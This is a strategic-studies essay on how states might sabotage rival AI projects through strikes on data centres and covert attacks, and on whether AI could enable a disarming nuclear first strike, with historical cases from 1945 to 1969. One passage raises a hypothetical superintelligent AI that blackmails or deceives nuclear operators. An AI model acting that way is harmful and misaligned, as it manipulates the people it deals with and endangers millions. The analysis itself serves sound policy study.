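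The model is a diagram of causes and effects with no numerical simulation, so it cannot show how many months an attack would delay a project or whether the gain would justify the risk of retaliation. Clancy and Naugle also leave out poisoned training data, tampered chips and improvements in training efficiency. These omissions are serious because tampering may be the attacker's safest option and better algorithms are one of the defender's best ways to recover. The model also gives both countries the same structure, although the United States could replace lost chips much faster than China.

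### How much time would a strike buy?

A simple estimate needs only two numbers: the share of computing power that the strike destroys, and how fast computing power grows.

delay in years = ln(1 / share that survives) / ln(growth per year)

If a project's computing power grows fivefold a year, losing half of it would set the project back about five months (ln 2 / ln 5 = 0.43 years), the time it would need to double what is left.

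| Share destroyed | Delay at fivefold growth | Delay at threefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 28% (the five largest sites' share of the power Epoch tracks) | 2 months | 4 months |
| 50% | 5 months | 8 months |
| 90% | 17 months | 25 months |

The estimate treats the loss as permanent, as if destroying half the chips also halved all later deliveries. If new chips kept arriving on schedule, the project would recover much faster. Suppose it has 100 units of computing power and plans to have 500 in a year. A strike that destroys 50 units would leave it with 450 at year's end, only about three weeks behind schedule. A strike that destroys 90 would leave it about six weeks behind. These delays don't include the research lost in the meantime.

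*Can the U.S. and China deny AI* finds the same effect in a more detailed model. Destroying between 50% and 90% of a country's existing computing power delays superintelligence very little. Destroying chip factories causes a maximum delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early, when there may be little evidence that superintelligence is close. By the time the evidence is strong, the defender has already installed most of the chips it needs. Attacking data centres and factories together extends the period in which a strike is useful. The most effective campaign continues after the first strikes, destroying 90% of new computing power every month.

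The post estimates an overall delay of one to five years, and in its scenarios an attack in the last year before superintelligence never causes a delay of more than three years. These figures depend on forecasts of chip production and on the AI Futures Project's model of software progress, both very uncertain. They also assume that the defender keeps building whatever the cost. Private investors might refuse to pay for new facilities that could also be attacked, and the government would then have to take over.

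Several other things would shorten the delay:

- **Pooling.** A government could give the surviving chips to its leading company. Suppose that company had a quarter of the country's computing power before a strike destroyed half of the total. If it then received 90% of what was left, it would have 45% of the original total, almost twice as much as before. In the forum post's model, pooling nearly cancels out a combined strike on data centres and factories. A weak strike can even speed up the leading project.
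- **Better algorithms.** If new methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, and computing power itself grew fivefold, losing half the chips would cost about three months instead of five. The saving would be smaller in practice, because developing new methods also takes computing power.
- **Surviving weights.** The company would not have to train its existing models again, and could put them to work on research as soon as it had enough chips.

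Replacing a destroyed data centre could also be slow. An American developer expects to complete a 60-megawatt AI data centre in Texas in under eight months, according to CNA's *Giga Energy signs $1 billion lease for Texas AI data center*. But Colossus 2 is about 20 times that size, and its replacement would need chips that other customers had already ordered. If the strike also hit chip factories in Taiwan, there might be no chips to buy.

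### Is the delay longer than the gap?

An intelligence explosion would make each month of delay more valuable. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the period from when AI automates the engineering work of building AI to when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In its model, this takes 18 months at full speed, so a five-month delay would equal more than a quarter of that time.

In the same model, however, a laboratory could make up some of the time lost to a temporary stoppage, because chips keep arriving during the pause and it resumes with more computing power. If its stock of chips were growing fivefold a year, a laboratory that a cyberattack halted for five months would return with about twice as many, provided the attack left the hardware and deliveries intact.

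On the simple estimate, destroying half of America's computing power would set the United States back five to eight months, roughly enough to close the six-to-nine-month gap between American and Chinese models. But the gap in chips is much larger. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the American advantage in computing power at tenfold in November 2025, equivalent to a lead of one or two years. If China destroyed half of America's computing power, the United States would still have five times as much as China. China would have to destroy about 90% to draw level, and then protect its own data centres from retaliation. It would also have fewer new American models to learn from.

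An American attack on Chinese AI would need to achieve less than a Chinese attack on American AI, because the United States is already ahead. China would also take longer to recover. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. A strike that would delay the United States by five months might therefore delay China by much more. This fits Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that a state that already has AGI is more likely to attack than one that is behind.

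Neither side could do this with a single raid. The forum post puts the number of targets at several dozen, and many sites would need more than one hit. If there were 30 sites and each attack had a 90% chance of success, the chance of destroying all 30 would be about 4%, though the attacker would destroy 27 on average. According to the post, such an operation would be enormously difficult for the United States and almost infeasible for China, whose armed forces are less able to strike at long range. Attacking the American supply chain would also hurt China, which depends on Nvidia chips.

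China's computing power may also be hard to find. The country had 633 large data centres in 2023, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). Most were not built for advanced AI, but an attacker would have to know which ones to target.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began a war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A drone that came down nearby damaged a third, in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power, and in some places the water used to put out fires caused further damage, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). The sites had guards, fences and cameras, which can stop intruders but not missiles or drones.

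Amazon divides each region into at least three zones, so that the others can take over if one fails. Halverson reported in *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech's exposure* that the strikes badly impaired two of the three zones in the UAE, and that extra traffic strained the third. Banking apps and company systems in the region stopped working. Users elsewhere noticed little disruption, whereas earlier software faults at Amazon had interrupted services globally.

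The damage lasted much longer than the first reports suggested. Two days after the strikes, Amazon said recovery in the UAE was progressing. By May, it had suspended billing for the UAE region and expected repairs to take several months, according to Bug's *Popravak podatkovnih centara u UAE-u i Bahreinu trajat će mjesecima*. In September, more than 130 services were still disrupted in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain, and Amazon had restored only five in each country, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*.

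Amazon then announced that it could not recover any data that customers had stored only in one of the UAE zones. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that the Bahrain region was effectively offline, with damage in several zones. Customers with copies elsewhere could carry on, and so could an AI company that kept its weights in several places.

About a month after the strikes, Iran warned that it considered Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta, Nvidia and other American companies legitimate targets in the Gulf. It then threatened the $30 billion Stargate data centre that OpenAI was due to use in the UAE. Clancy and Naugle note that Iran did not carry out the threat, but the danger may still have affected the project. In September OpenAI had not signed a lease, and the deal appeared to have stalled. But Amazon and Microsoft both said they would open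 data centres in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year.

A few drones put an Amazon data centre out of action for more than six months. But that is a poor guide to how long a great power would need to recover, because Amazon had little reason to hurry back to a war zone when it could move customers to Europe or America. A government racing to superintelligence would spend far more on repairs, or install new chips somewhere else.

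The strikes are also weak evidence about whether one great power would attack another's data centres. Iran was already at war, so it did not have to decide whether to start one. It has no nuclear weapons, and it hit an American company's buildings in small neighbouring states, not on American soil. The sites were within 200 miles of Iran, whereas Tennessee is thousands of miles from China. The data centres ran ordinary cloud services, so losing them did not show whether a strike can slow frontier research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) mentions strikes on data centres as an option for states that fear a rival's superintelligence, but points out that the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons.

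### Hardening, burial, dispersal and air defence

UAE officials have since discussed building data centres underground and placing drone defences beside them, Hindustan Times reported. In the United States, American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) argues that keeping computing power running in an emergency is now a national security priority.

Money is probably not the main obstacle to burying AI data centres. A data centre costs at least $50 billion per gigawatt, largely because of the chips. If burial added a quarter to that, the extra $12.5 billion per gigawatt would be a large sum for a company but a modest one for a government that feared losing a war.

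The time hardening takes matters more. If it added six months to every new site while computing power grew fivefold a year, the project would always have less than half the computing power it would have without hardening. On the simple estimate, it would lose more from this delay than from a strike that destroyed half its chips. If hardening took only two extra months and gave complete protection, it would be worthwhile if the chance of such a strike were above about 40%. For a strike that destroyed 90% of the chips, the threshold would be about 12%. Hardening is worth more than this suggests if it also discourages an attack.

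Burial protects a data centre's chips better than its power and cooling systems. Computers that use a gigawatt of power produce a gigawatt of heat, which has to escape, and the site needs power lines or its own generators. An attacker who couldn't reach the chips might still be able to shut them down. The owner would lose less than if the chips were destroyed, because it could repair the power supply and switch them on again. Large excavations and cooling equipment would also be visible in satellite images.

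Dispersing an AI project forces an attacker to hit more sites, and a company can begin by renting space in existing buildings. But the chips in a large training run have to exchange data constantly, which is slower and harder over long distances. Automated research is probably easier to spread out, since many copies of a model can work on separate experiments. Companies are moving towards larger campuses because these suit large training runs, so a government that wanted dispersal would have to pay them to do something less efficient.

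Air defence is most useful against small attacks. Iran fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE during the war, and the UAE shot many down, but a handful disabled Amazon's sites. A great power could send faster missiles in larger numbers. Defending several dozen sites against these would take interceptors away from cities and military bases, and some missiles would still get through.

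### Attributing covert sabotage

Covert sabotage can look like an ordinary fault, so a government may not know it has been attacked. Iranian engineers had this problem when the Stuxnet computer worm damaged their centrifuges. By contrast, a government can usually tell where a missile came from. Help Net Security notes that cyberattacks and supply chain interference leave less evidence of who acted than a physical strike does.

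This makes retaliation a weaker deterrent. In the earlier bargaining example, a strike that gained the laggard two years was worth 0.43 to it, and one that let it catch up was worth 2.25. Suppose the leader would respond by inflicting a loss of 5, but only if it could identify the attacker. A 9% chance of identification would deter the first strike, but deterring the second would require a chance above 45%. A laggard therefore has most reason to risk a strike when it expects the strike to let it catch up.

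Secrecy also has disadvantages for the attacker. A company that mistakes sabotage for a fault will fix the fault and start again, without learning that a rival wants it to stop. The attacker could reveal the sabotage, but would then lose its protection from retaliation. A very damaging covert attack is more likely to prompt a thorough investigation, so the attacks that are easiest to deny may delay a project the least.

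A government that is uncertain who caused an incident can also blame a rival that was not responsible. If a fire destroyed a leading American data centre during an intelligence explosion, the cause might be faulty equipment, a domestic opponent of AI, a criminal group or a third country that wanted the United States and China to fight. Investigators might need months to find out. A country seven months ahead could lose most of its lead in that time, so its government would be under pressure to retaliate before it knew who was responsible.

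## Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

A state that can still retaliate after a nuclear attack is hard to conquer, however weak it is in other ways. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population. Its nuclear weapons still make it quite secure against invasion, even by the United States, which has thousands more warheads. If AI made a disarming first strike possible, a state behind in AI would lose this protection.

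In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, examined whether AI could disarm a nuclear power. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, they described three ways to stop a rival from retaliating. An attacker could destroy the rival's weapons before launch, disable its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), or shoot down its missiles in flight. It would probably have to combine all three, because none is likely to work completely.

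### What an attacker would have to destroy

Each part of a nuclear force survives attack in a different way, so an attacker has to solve several problems at almost the same time.

| Part of the force | How it survives | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | Concrete and steel, and launch within minutes of a warning | A nearly direct hit on every silo before the missiles leave |
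| Mobile launchers | Movement, camouflage and tunnels | The position of each launcher when a weapon arrives |
| Submarines | Silence, in a very large ocean | The position of every submarine at sea, and a weapon close to each |
| Bombers | Dispersal, or taking off on warning | An attack that arrives before take-off, or air defences that stop them |
| NC3 | Duplicate systems, deep bunkers and airborne command posts | A way to block every route a launch order could take |

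The United States, Russia and China rely on these methods to different degrees. The figures below are public estimates for about 2026. The estimates for China are the roughest because its government publishes no figures.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silos for long-range missiles | 400 loaded | 126 | About 350, many possibly empty |
| Mobile launchers for long-range missiles | 0 | 198 | 100 or more |
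| Missile submarines | 14 | 12 or 13 | 6 |
| Nuclear-capable long-range bombers | About 60 | 58 | About 20 |

The Russian missile numbers come from *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), a survey in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. It lists 13 submarines, while the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* lists 12. In *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that the United States has about 3,700 warheads, about 1,770 of them deployed. China has roughly 600 warheads in total.

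Missing one submarine would be far worse for an attacker than missing one missile truck. Russia's 13 submarines can carry about 930 warheads, or some 70 each, while a truck-mounted Yars missile carries perhaps three.

Silos are the easiest targets to find, but destroying China's 350 silos at two warheads each would take 700 warheads, about 40% of those the United States has deployed. Unless the attacker knew which silos were empty, it would have to hit those too.

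A disarming attack would also have to be quick. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) count about 2,100 warheads worldwide on high alert, ready for use at short notice. All of them are American, Russian, British or French, so a surprise attack might catch much of China's force unready.

### The arithmetic of a perfect strike

If an attacker has the same chance p of destroying each of n launchers, and the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying them all is pⁿ. The last column of the table applies this to Russia's 198 mobile launchers.

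| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 50 | Chance of destroying all 50 | Chance of destroying all 198 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% | 82% |

In the earlier bargaining example, an expected cost of war above 8 deterred a leader with AGI. If ordinary fighting added 1 to that cost and nuclear retaliation added 100, the leader would have to be at least 93% sure that no weapon would survive before attacking. To be that sure of destroying 50 launchers, it would need a more than 99.8% chance of destroying each one. The odds are worse against a force with several parts. A 90% chance of destroying all of each of four groups (silos, mobile launchers, submarines and bombers) gives only a 66% chance of destroying all four.

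Uncertainty about a target's location limits the benefit of firing more weapons at it. Suppose the attacker knows a launcher's position 95% of the time, and a weapon aimed at the right place destroys it 90% of the time. One weapon then has an 86% chance of destroying the launcher, and two have a 94% chance. More weapons cannot raise the chance above 95%, because in the other 5% of cases they would all land in the same wrong place.

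Failures can also affect many targets at once, which sometimes improves the odds of a perfect strike. If the 99% success rate means the system works perfectly 99 times in 100 and otherwise fails completely, the chance of destroying all 50 launchers is 99%, compared with 60% if the attacks are independent. But when the system fails, all 50 survive. Suppose instead that the attacks are otherwise independent, but there is a 10% chance that the defender has secretly found a way to deceive the attacker's sensors, which would cut the success rate of each attack from 99% to 50%. The chance of a perfect strike falls to 54%, and if the deception works, about 25 launchers survive.

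Decoys force the attacker either to hit many more targets or to tell real ones from fakes. If a defender adds 150 convincing decoys to its 50 launchers, the attacker needs four times as many weapons to hit everything. The attacker could instead use AI to pick out the real launchers. But if the AI had an independent 98% chance of recognising each one, it would miss one on average, and the chance of finding all 50 would be only 36%.

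The attacker cannot find out in advance which of these calculations applies. It would need about 300 consecutive successful tests to show with 95% confidence that a weapon works at least 99% of the time. A government could run that many tests on some components, at great expense, but it could not rehearse a simultaneous attack on a rival's actual submarines, launchers and bunkers. Fearon contrasts such an attack with a complex air traffic system, which runs every day. AI could improve simulations of the attack, but nobody would have real results to check them against.

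### Tracking mobile launchers

AI could probably help an attacker soonest by tracking mobile launchers, because much of the necessary data already exists. According to Winter-Levy, the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. China has paraded its launchers through Beijing, so developers could train a model to recognise them. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) argued that advanced technology was already giving the United States and others a growing ability to attack mobile nuclear forces.

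Faster analysis shrinks the area an attacker has to hit. Suppose a mobile launcher drives at 40 km/h, analysts need 30 minutes to find it in a satellite image, and a missile takes another 30 minutes to arrive. The launcher could then be anywhere within 40 km of where the satellite saw it, an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. If AI reduced the analysis time to almost nothing, the area would fall to about 1,260 square kilometres, which is still large. If the missile also arrived in 10 minutes, the area would be about 140 square kilometres. Real areas would be smaller, because launchers have to use passable ground.

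AI therefore helps most when the attacker also has weapons close by, or satellites that can follow the launcher until a weapon arrives. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) proposes a large constellation of radar satellites, which can see at night and through cloud. The United States plans to launch its first satellite of this kind in 2028. Pimpale also notes that submarine-launched missiles on a low trajectory could cover 2,000 km in 10 minutes.

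The defender has many cheap countermeasures. It can hide launchers in tunnels or under bridges, stretch netting over roads, build decoys and jam radar. Driving the launchers 50% faster would more than double the area to search. *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald, 2023) argued that researchers had vastly underestimated how hard the launchers are to track because they assumed the defender would operate them badly. MacDonald's MIT thesis, *Hide and Seek*, found that countermeasures to radar satellites are inexpensive or already available, and concluded that such satellites were unlikely to upset strategic stability.

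This makes a reliable strike on every launcher doubtful, but only if the defender takes these precautions. A government that did not know how good its rival's image analysis had become might keep its launchers in their garrisons, where they are easy to find.

### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most light, so navies mainly listen for submarines. Engineers have made modern submarines so quiet that they occasionally collide underwater.

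An AI system could separate the faint sound of a submarine from the noise of waves, whales and ships. It could combine that sound with magnetic readings and satellite images of the submarine's wake on the surface. It could also steer underwater drones to follow a detected submarine. But the attacker would still need enormous numbers of sensors and drones, which have limited endurance and cannot easily communicate in secret over long distances. It would also need a weapon near every submarine, since any submarine that escaped could launch its missiles.

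*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) examines the technologies that people most often expect to expose submarines. It finds that, of these, only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, could improve detection, and only gradually. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, also by Sanchez, explains that quantum sensors do not address the real obstacles, while satellites and lasers would need advances far beyond anything plausible in the foreseeable future.

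Pimpale is more optimistic about detecting submarines from satellites. Radar can detect some wakes, and laser pulses at certain frequencies can detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface. But Pimpale concedes that the wakes appear only in certain conditions, that the lasers need clear weather, and that only underwater drones could track a submarine continuously. Sanchez has the stronger case on today's technology, because an attacker cannot plan a disarming strike if it loses track of its target whenever clouds arrive.

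False alarms also limit what better algorithms can do. Suppose an attacker searches for ten submarines in 20 million square kilometres of ocean, divided into 200,000 squares. If its system wrongly reports a submarine in only 0.1% of the empty squares, each sweep produces about 200 false reports. Repeated sweeps would remove many of them, but the submarines would keep moving between sweeps. Stefanick (2025) argues in *Undersea nuclear forces* that there are fundamental limits to how much useful information a computer can extract from noisy and deceptive data. A defender can add to the noise by playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers.

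American missile submarines hide in the open Atlantic and Pacific. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect, so they patrol near home in areas called bastions, where aircraft, warships and mines can protect them. Stefanick expects new sensors to help the defender more than the attacker, because sensors are easier to install and maintain in waters near home. He concludes that the missile submarines of all three countries should remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond.

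According to Winter-Levy, at times between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open ocean. The United States had 96 attack submarines in 1985 but only 50 in 2022, so it would find a similar campaign harder today.

China is probably more exposed than Russia. If three of its six submarines were at sea and the United States had a 90% chance of destroying each, it would have a 73% chance of destroying all three. Those odds would be too low for most leaders, but they are much higher than any plausible figure for Russia's whole force.

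### Missile defence

Missile defence would be useful to an attacker mainly after a first strike, because it would face only the surviving missiles. Suppose 20 warheads survive. If the defence has a 90% chance of stopping each one, an average of two get through, and the chance of stopping all 20 is 12%. If it has a 99% chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping all 20 rises to 82%.

An interception rate close to 99% would be extremely hard to achieve. A system has less than 30 minutes to detect a launch, track objects moving at about 20 times the speed of sound and hit them. Winter-Levy cites a plan to spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on an American system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's. AI could predict trajectories, help distinguish warheads from decoys and design lighter interceptors. But the attacker would have to train the AI on data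 about its rivals' decoys, and the rivals can hide or falsify that data during their missile tests.

Pimpale argues that AI could change the cost of defence, which has always favoured the side firing the missiles. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, a defender that tries to match its rival's spending will lose. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defender could afford tens of thousands of them, perhaps based in orbit.

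That example requires interceptors to become 100 times cheaper, whereas Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. A tenfold cut would make an interceptor as expensive as the missile. Even that looks ambitious given the accounts of two space launch companies that Pimpale cites. Research and administration are roughly 50–70% of their spending, so if AI made all of that free and other costs stayed the same, prices would fall only by a factor of two or three. Pimpale also expects components to become cheaper and AI to take over some engineering work in factories, which would lower prices further. But the rival can still add decoys for much less than the price of a missile.

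The rival could also bypass missile defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it fears American missile defences. Fearon suggests that other states might smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country in advance. He points out that drug smugglers succeed despite large efforts to stop them, and that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before attacking its airfields. These methods would preserve deterrence, but they would be frightening. A bomb hidden in a foreign city could go off by accident, or someone else could get hold of it.

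### Cyberattacks on command and control

Physical attacks on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) have clear limits. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit, and AI cannot change that. AI might help an attacker find mobile command posts or warning satellites. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack is the most plausible danger and the hardest to assess. AI can search software for unknown weaknesses much faster than people can, and a cyberattack might blind an early warning system or delay a launch order.

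The American nuclear command and control system alone has more than 150 separate parts, some of them decades old, and an attacker would have to understand and penetrate many of them. The attacker would also have to remain undetected until the strike. A rival that discovered the intrusion might conclude that an attack was coming. The attacker could test its malware only on its own model of the rival's system, and secrecy around that system would make the model incomplete.

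Fearon expects a threatened state to isolate its nuclear systems more strictly from outside networks and to send orders using random codes printed on paper. But people would still operate those systems, and a sufficiently capable AI might blackmail or deceive them. Fearon admits he does not know what could be done against an AI that could manipulate anyone it chose, but says nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems in such a world.

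Even a successful cyberattack would probably only delay retaliation, because the weapons would still exist. The attacker would have to destroy them before the rival restored communications. Retaliation might not even require new orders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that tells the commander what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to launch a counterattack if its leaders were killed. An attacker that cut off a government's communications might therefore trigger the retaliation it was trying to prevent.

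Defenders can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses, but outsiders don't know how much they already depend on AI. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, says it is increasingly uncertain how far states are integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

### Are nuclear forces becoming more vulnerable?

Lieber and Press (2017) argued that computers had already made nuclear forces much easier to destroy. States traditionally protected their weapons by hardening them, as with silos, or by hiding them, as with mobile launchers and submarines. More accurate missiles have undermined hardening, and better sensors have undermined concealment. Halving a weapon's average miss distance lets it destroy the same hardened target with roughly an eighth of the explosive power, so an attacker could use smaller warheads that kill fewer civilians. Pimpale suggests that future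 strikes might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could weaken the moral taboo against nuclear use.

Fearon replies that an attacker needs near certainty, and that greater intelligence can't always provide it. He objects to imagining an AI with unlimited powers, since no policy could protect anyone against one. Even a superintelligence could not predict a route that a commander chose by tossing a coin in private. To disarm a nuclear power, it would also have to get thousands of machines and people to perform a task they had never done before.

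Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose work Fearon draws on, goes further, arguing that combining the data needed to find a whole nuclear force may be too hard for any computer, however intelligent its software. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Even if an exact solution is impossible, an approximate one may still be useful, particularly to a leader willing to accept some retaliation. Geist's other argument is more persuasive. As Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises it, AI could be a "fog of war machine" because it would make deception more effective. The defender could use AI to decide where to put decoys and how to make them behave like real launchers. This favours the defender, which only has to create doubt that the attacker must then resolve.

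Lieber and Press argue that nuclear forces are more vulnerable than they were during the Cold War, and Fearon argues that no attacker could count on destroying all of them. Both claims can be true. Lieber and Press differ from Fearon mainly over what would follow if an attacker could destroy most of a country's nuclear forces.

Many academics think that destroying most of a nuclear power's arsenal would make little difference. If a strike destroyed 90% of Russia's warheads, the rest could still devastate the United States. Supporters of damage limitation, which has long been American policy, think there is an enormous difference between losing two cities and losing 20. They also argue that a government that could limit its losses could threaten escalation more credibly. North Korea supports the academics' view, since its small arsenal has been enough to deter invasion, though its ability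 to bombard Seoul with conventional weapons also helps explain this.

The disagreement is about politics as much as technology. AI might never give the leading country a perfect strike, but it might still reduce the expected retaliation from 300 warheads to five. Most heads of government would consider even five unacceptable in peacetime, but one who believed that nuclear war was about to start anyway might accept that.

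### What a frightened laggard might do

Fearon thinks a leader who believed the chances of success had improved would still be unlikely to plan a strike outside a crisis. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. Suppose a government expects to lose 100 if its rival strikes first, 90 if it strikes first itself, and nothing if neither attacks. Striking first makes sense only if the government thinks the chance of a rival attack is above 90%. If better targeting reduces its loss from striking first to 40, the threshold falls to 40%. AI could therefore make crises unstable long before it made a perfect strike possible.

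As Karl Mueller pointed out, a state that is behind in AI could act on a fear of being disarmed even if that fear were mistaken. Most of its possible responses would better protect its weapons but also make it easier for a war to start.

A nuclear power that fears being disarmed could move its mobile launchers out of their bases and send more submarines to sea. This is among the safest measures, but the country leading in AI might mistake it for preparation for an attack. Launchers that move faster and more often are also more likely to have accidents. If their crews use radios less to avoid detection, the government may find it harder to reach them, even to cancel an order.

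Launch on warning would protect missiles in silos, because the laggard would fire them before the enemy's weapons arrived. But its government would have only minutes to decide whether the warning was real. If the laggard also feared that hackers had entered its warning system, it could not trust an alarm or the absence of one. AI might help check the data, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's judgement over their own, even though AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong.

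A government that expected to lose contact with its forces could let lower-ranking officers launch nuclear weapons without further orders. Fakti's *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), a summary of the *Foreign Affairs* article, says that states may want fewer steps between an attack and their response. Delegating launch authority gives an enemy less to gain from attacking a state's leaders, but it lets more people start a nuclear war by mistake. If 12 submarine commanders could each launch on their own authority, and each had a one in 1,000 chance of launching wrongly during a crisis, the chance of at least one wrongful launch would be about 1.2%.

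Building more warheads and launchers would be slower but would leave more time for decisions. If a strike had a 95% chance of destroying each launcher, a laggard with 200 launchers would have ten left on average, compared with two or three if it had started with 50. But the leader might see the expansion as a threat and build more weapons too. In Pimpale's view, the laggard would lose such a race if AI made the leader's weapons much cheaper.

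Finally, the laggard could attack early. In a crisis, it might destroy the satellites tracking its launchers, which would open gaps in the leader's coverage. The leader would also lose some of its ability to see an attack coming, and might assume that one had begun. Before a crisis, the laggard might sabotage the leader's AI projects, though Pimpale notes that this would work only while the leader's advantage was small.

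### Could AI outpace the countermeasures?

Over the long run, the evidence favours Fearon. Defenders can hide, move, multiply and disguise their weapons, and they have an overwhelming reason to do so. Many of these steps need no advanced AI. The danger is greater in the short run, because the leading state's targeting could improve before its rival reacts.

Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage and how fast other states adapt. If the leader needed six months to make its rival's launchers trackable and the rival needed 18 months to notice and respond, the rival would be unusually vulnerable for a year. Slow bureaucracies could create such a gap even with ordinary progress.

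An intelligence explosion could make the gap between the leading power and a laggard much wider. Stefanick's and Sanchez's forecasts cover the coming decades, but they do not assume that AI will speed up research tenfold. If it did, 20 years of ordinary progress might take two years, which is too little time for a laggard to replace its submarine fleet.

This is the best argument against Fearon's confidence, but it applies to some technologies more than others. A large ocean surveillance network or thousands of orbiting interceptors would probably take years to build, in plain view of rivals. Software that found mobile launchers in images the leader already collected would need no visible construction, so the laggard might not learn of it until a crisis, if at all.

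Mobile launchers are therefore more likely than submarines to become vulnerable suddenly. But China could adapt its mobile force within weeks or months by putting up netting, building simple decoys and changing its driving patterns. It could take these steps before it had any evidence of an American breakthrough, at little cost and with little risk of provoking a war. A surprise breakthrough would be much more dangerous if it also exposed submarines, but that would probably require sensors and drones that do not yet exist in sufficient numbers.

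The leader's government would also have to trust the AI. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a system that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were, and would then risk American cities on that claim. Most presidents probably would not, at least at first. But in an intelligence explosion, the same AI might already have made a string of scientific discoveries that experts had thought impossible. Those discoveries would not prove that it had seen through China's decoys, because no opponent had been trying to deceive it when it made them. A president under pressure might overlook that difference, and the laggard could not rule that out.

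## When nuclear powers considered striking a rising rival, 1945–1969

American leaders considered attacking the Soviet Union in the decade after 1945 and China's nuclear sites in 1963–64, and the Soviet Union threatened to attack those Chinese sites in 1969. Neither country attacked. In all three cases, the state that considered striking was well ahead of its rival, so the cases are better evidence of what a leader in AI might do to a laggard than of what a laggard might do to the leader.

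### The American monopoly and the preventive-war debate

The United States was the only nuclear power until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. American officials expected the end of this monopoly to greatly shift the balance of power, because a few hundred Soviet bombs could destroy American cities that no enemy had been able to reach. NSC 68, a secret strategy paper written for President Truman in April 1950, projected that the Soviet Union would have 200 bombs by mid-1954.

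American officials had a poor idea of how soon the Soviet Union would get the bomb. The CIA thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely appear in mid-1953, and it repeated that forecast three weeks after the Soviets had tested one.

The idea of striking first was common in the American armed forces. The military historian Gentile writes that it influenced postwar planning, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans disliked the thought of attacking first. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, argued in 1946 that the United States should destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The historian Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) showed that such thinking reached senior officials and was most serious after the first Soviet atomic test, when the shift in power had begun. Buhite and Hamel's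 *War for Peace* (1990) follows the debate to 1955.

A few people argued openly for war. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, proposed starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the State Department disowned his speech. Days later, the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week.

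The American nuclear monopoly gave only a limited military advantage. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. It kept them unassembled, and a team of 39 needed more than two days to put one together. In May 1949 a military committee reported that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. NSC 68 rejected preventive war partly because it predicted that the Soviet government would survive an attack and use its army to dominate most of Europe and Asia. It also argued that many Americans would find a surprise attack morally repugnant.

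American production then grew quickly, and by 1954 the United States had well over 1,000 bombs. That year a group of military planners raised the possibility of provoking a war before the Soviet Union acquired a large force of hydrogen bombs. According to Vermont Public's *Preempt or Prevent*, Army chief Matthew Ridgway told President Eisenhower that the proposal went against the country's founding principles, and Eisenhower rejected it. But he allowed plans for a preemptive attack. The CIA thought the Soviet Union would need a month to assemble and deliver all its weapons, so General Curtis LeMay's bombers might have had time to strike after the preparations began.

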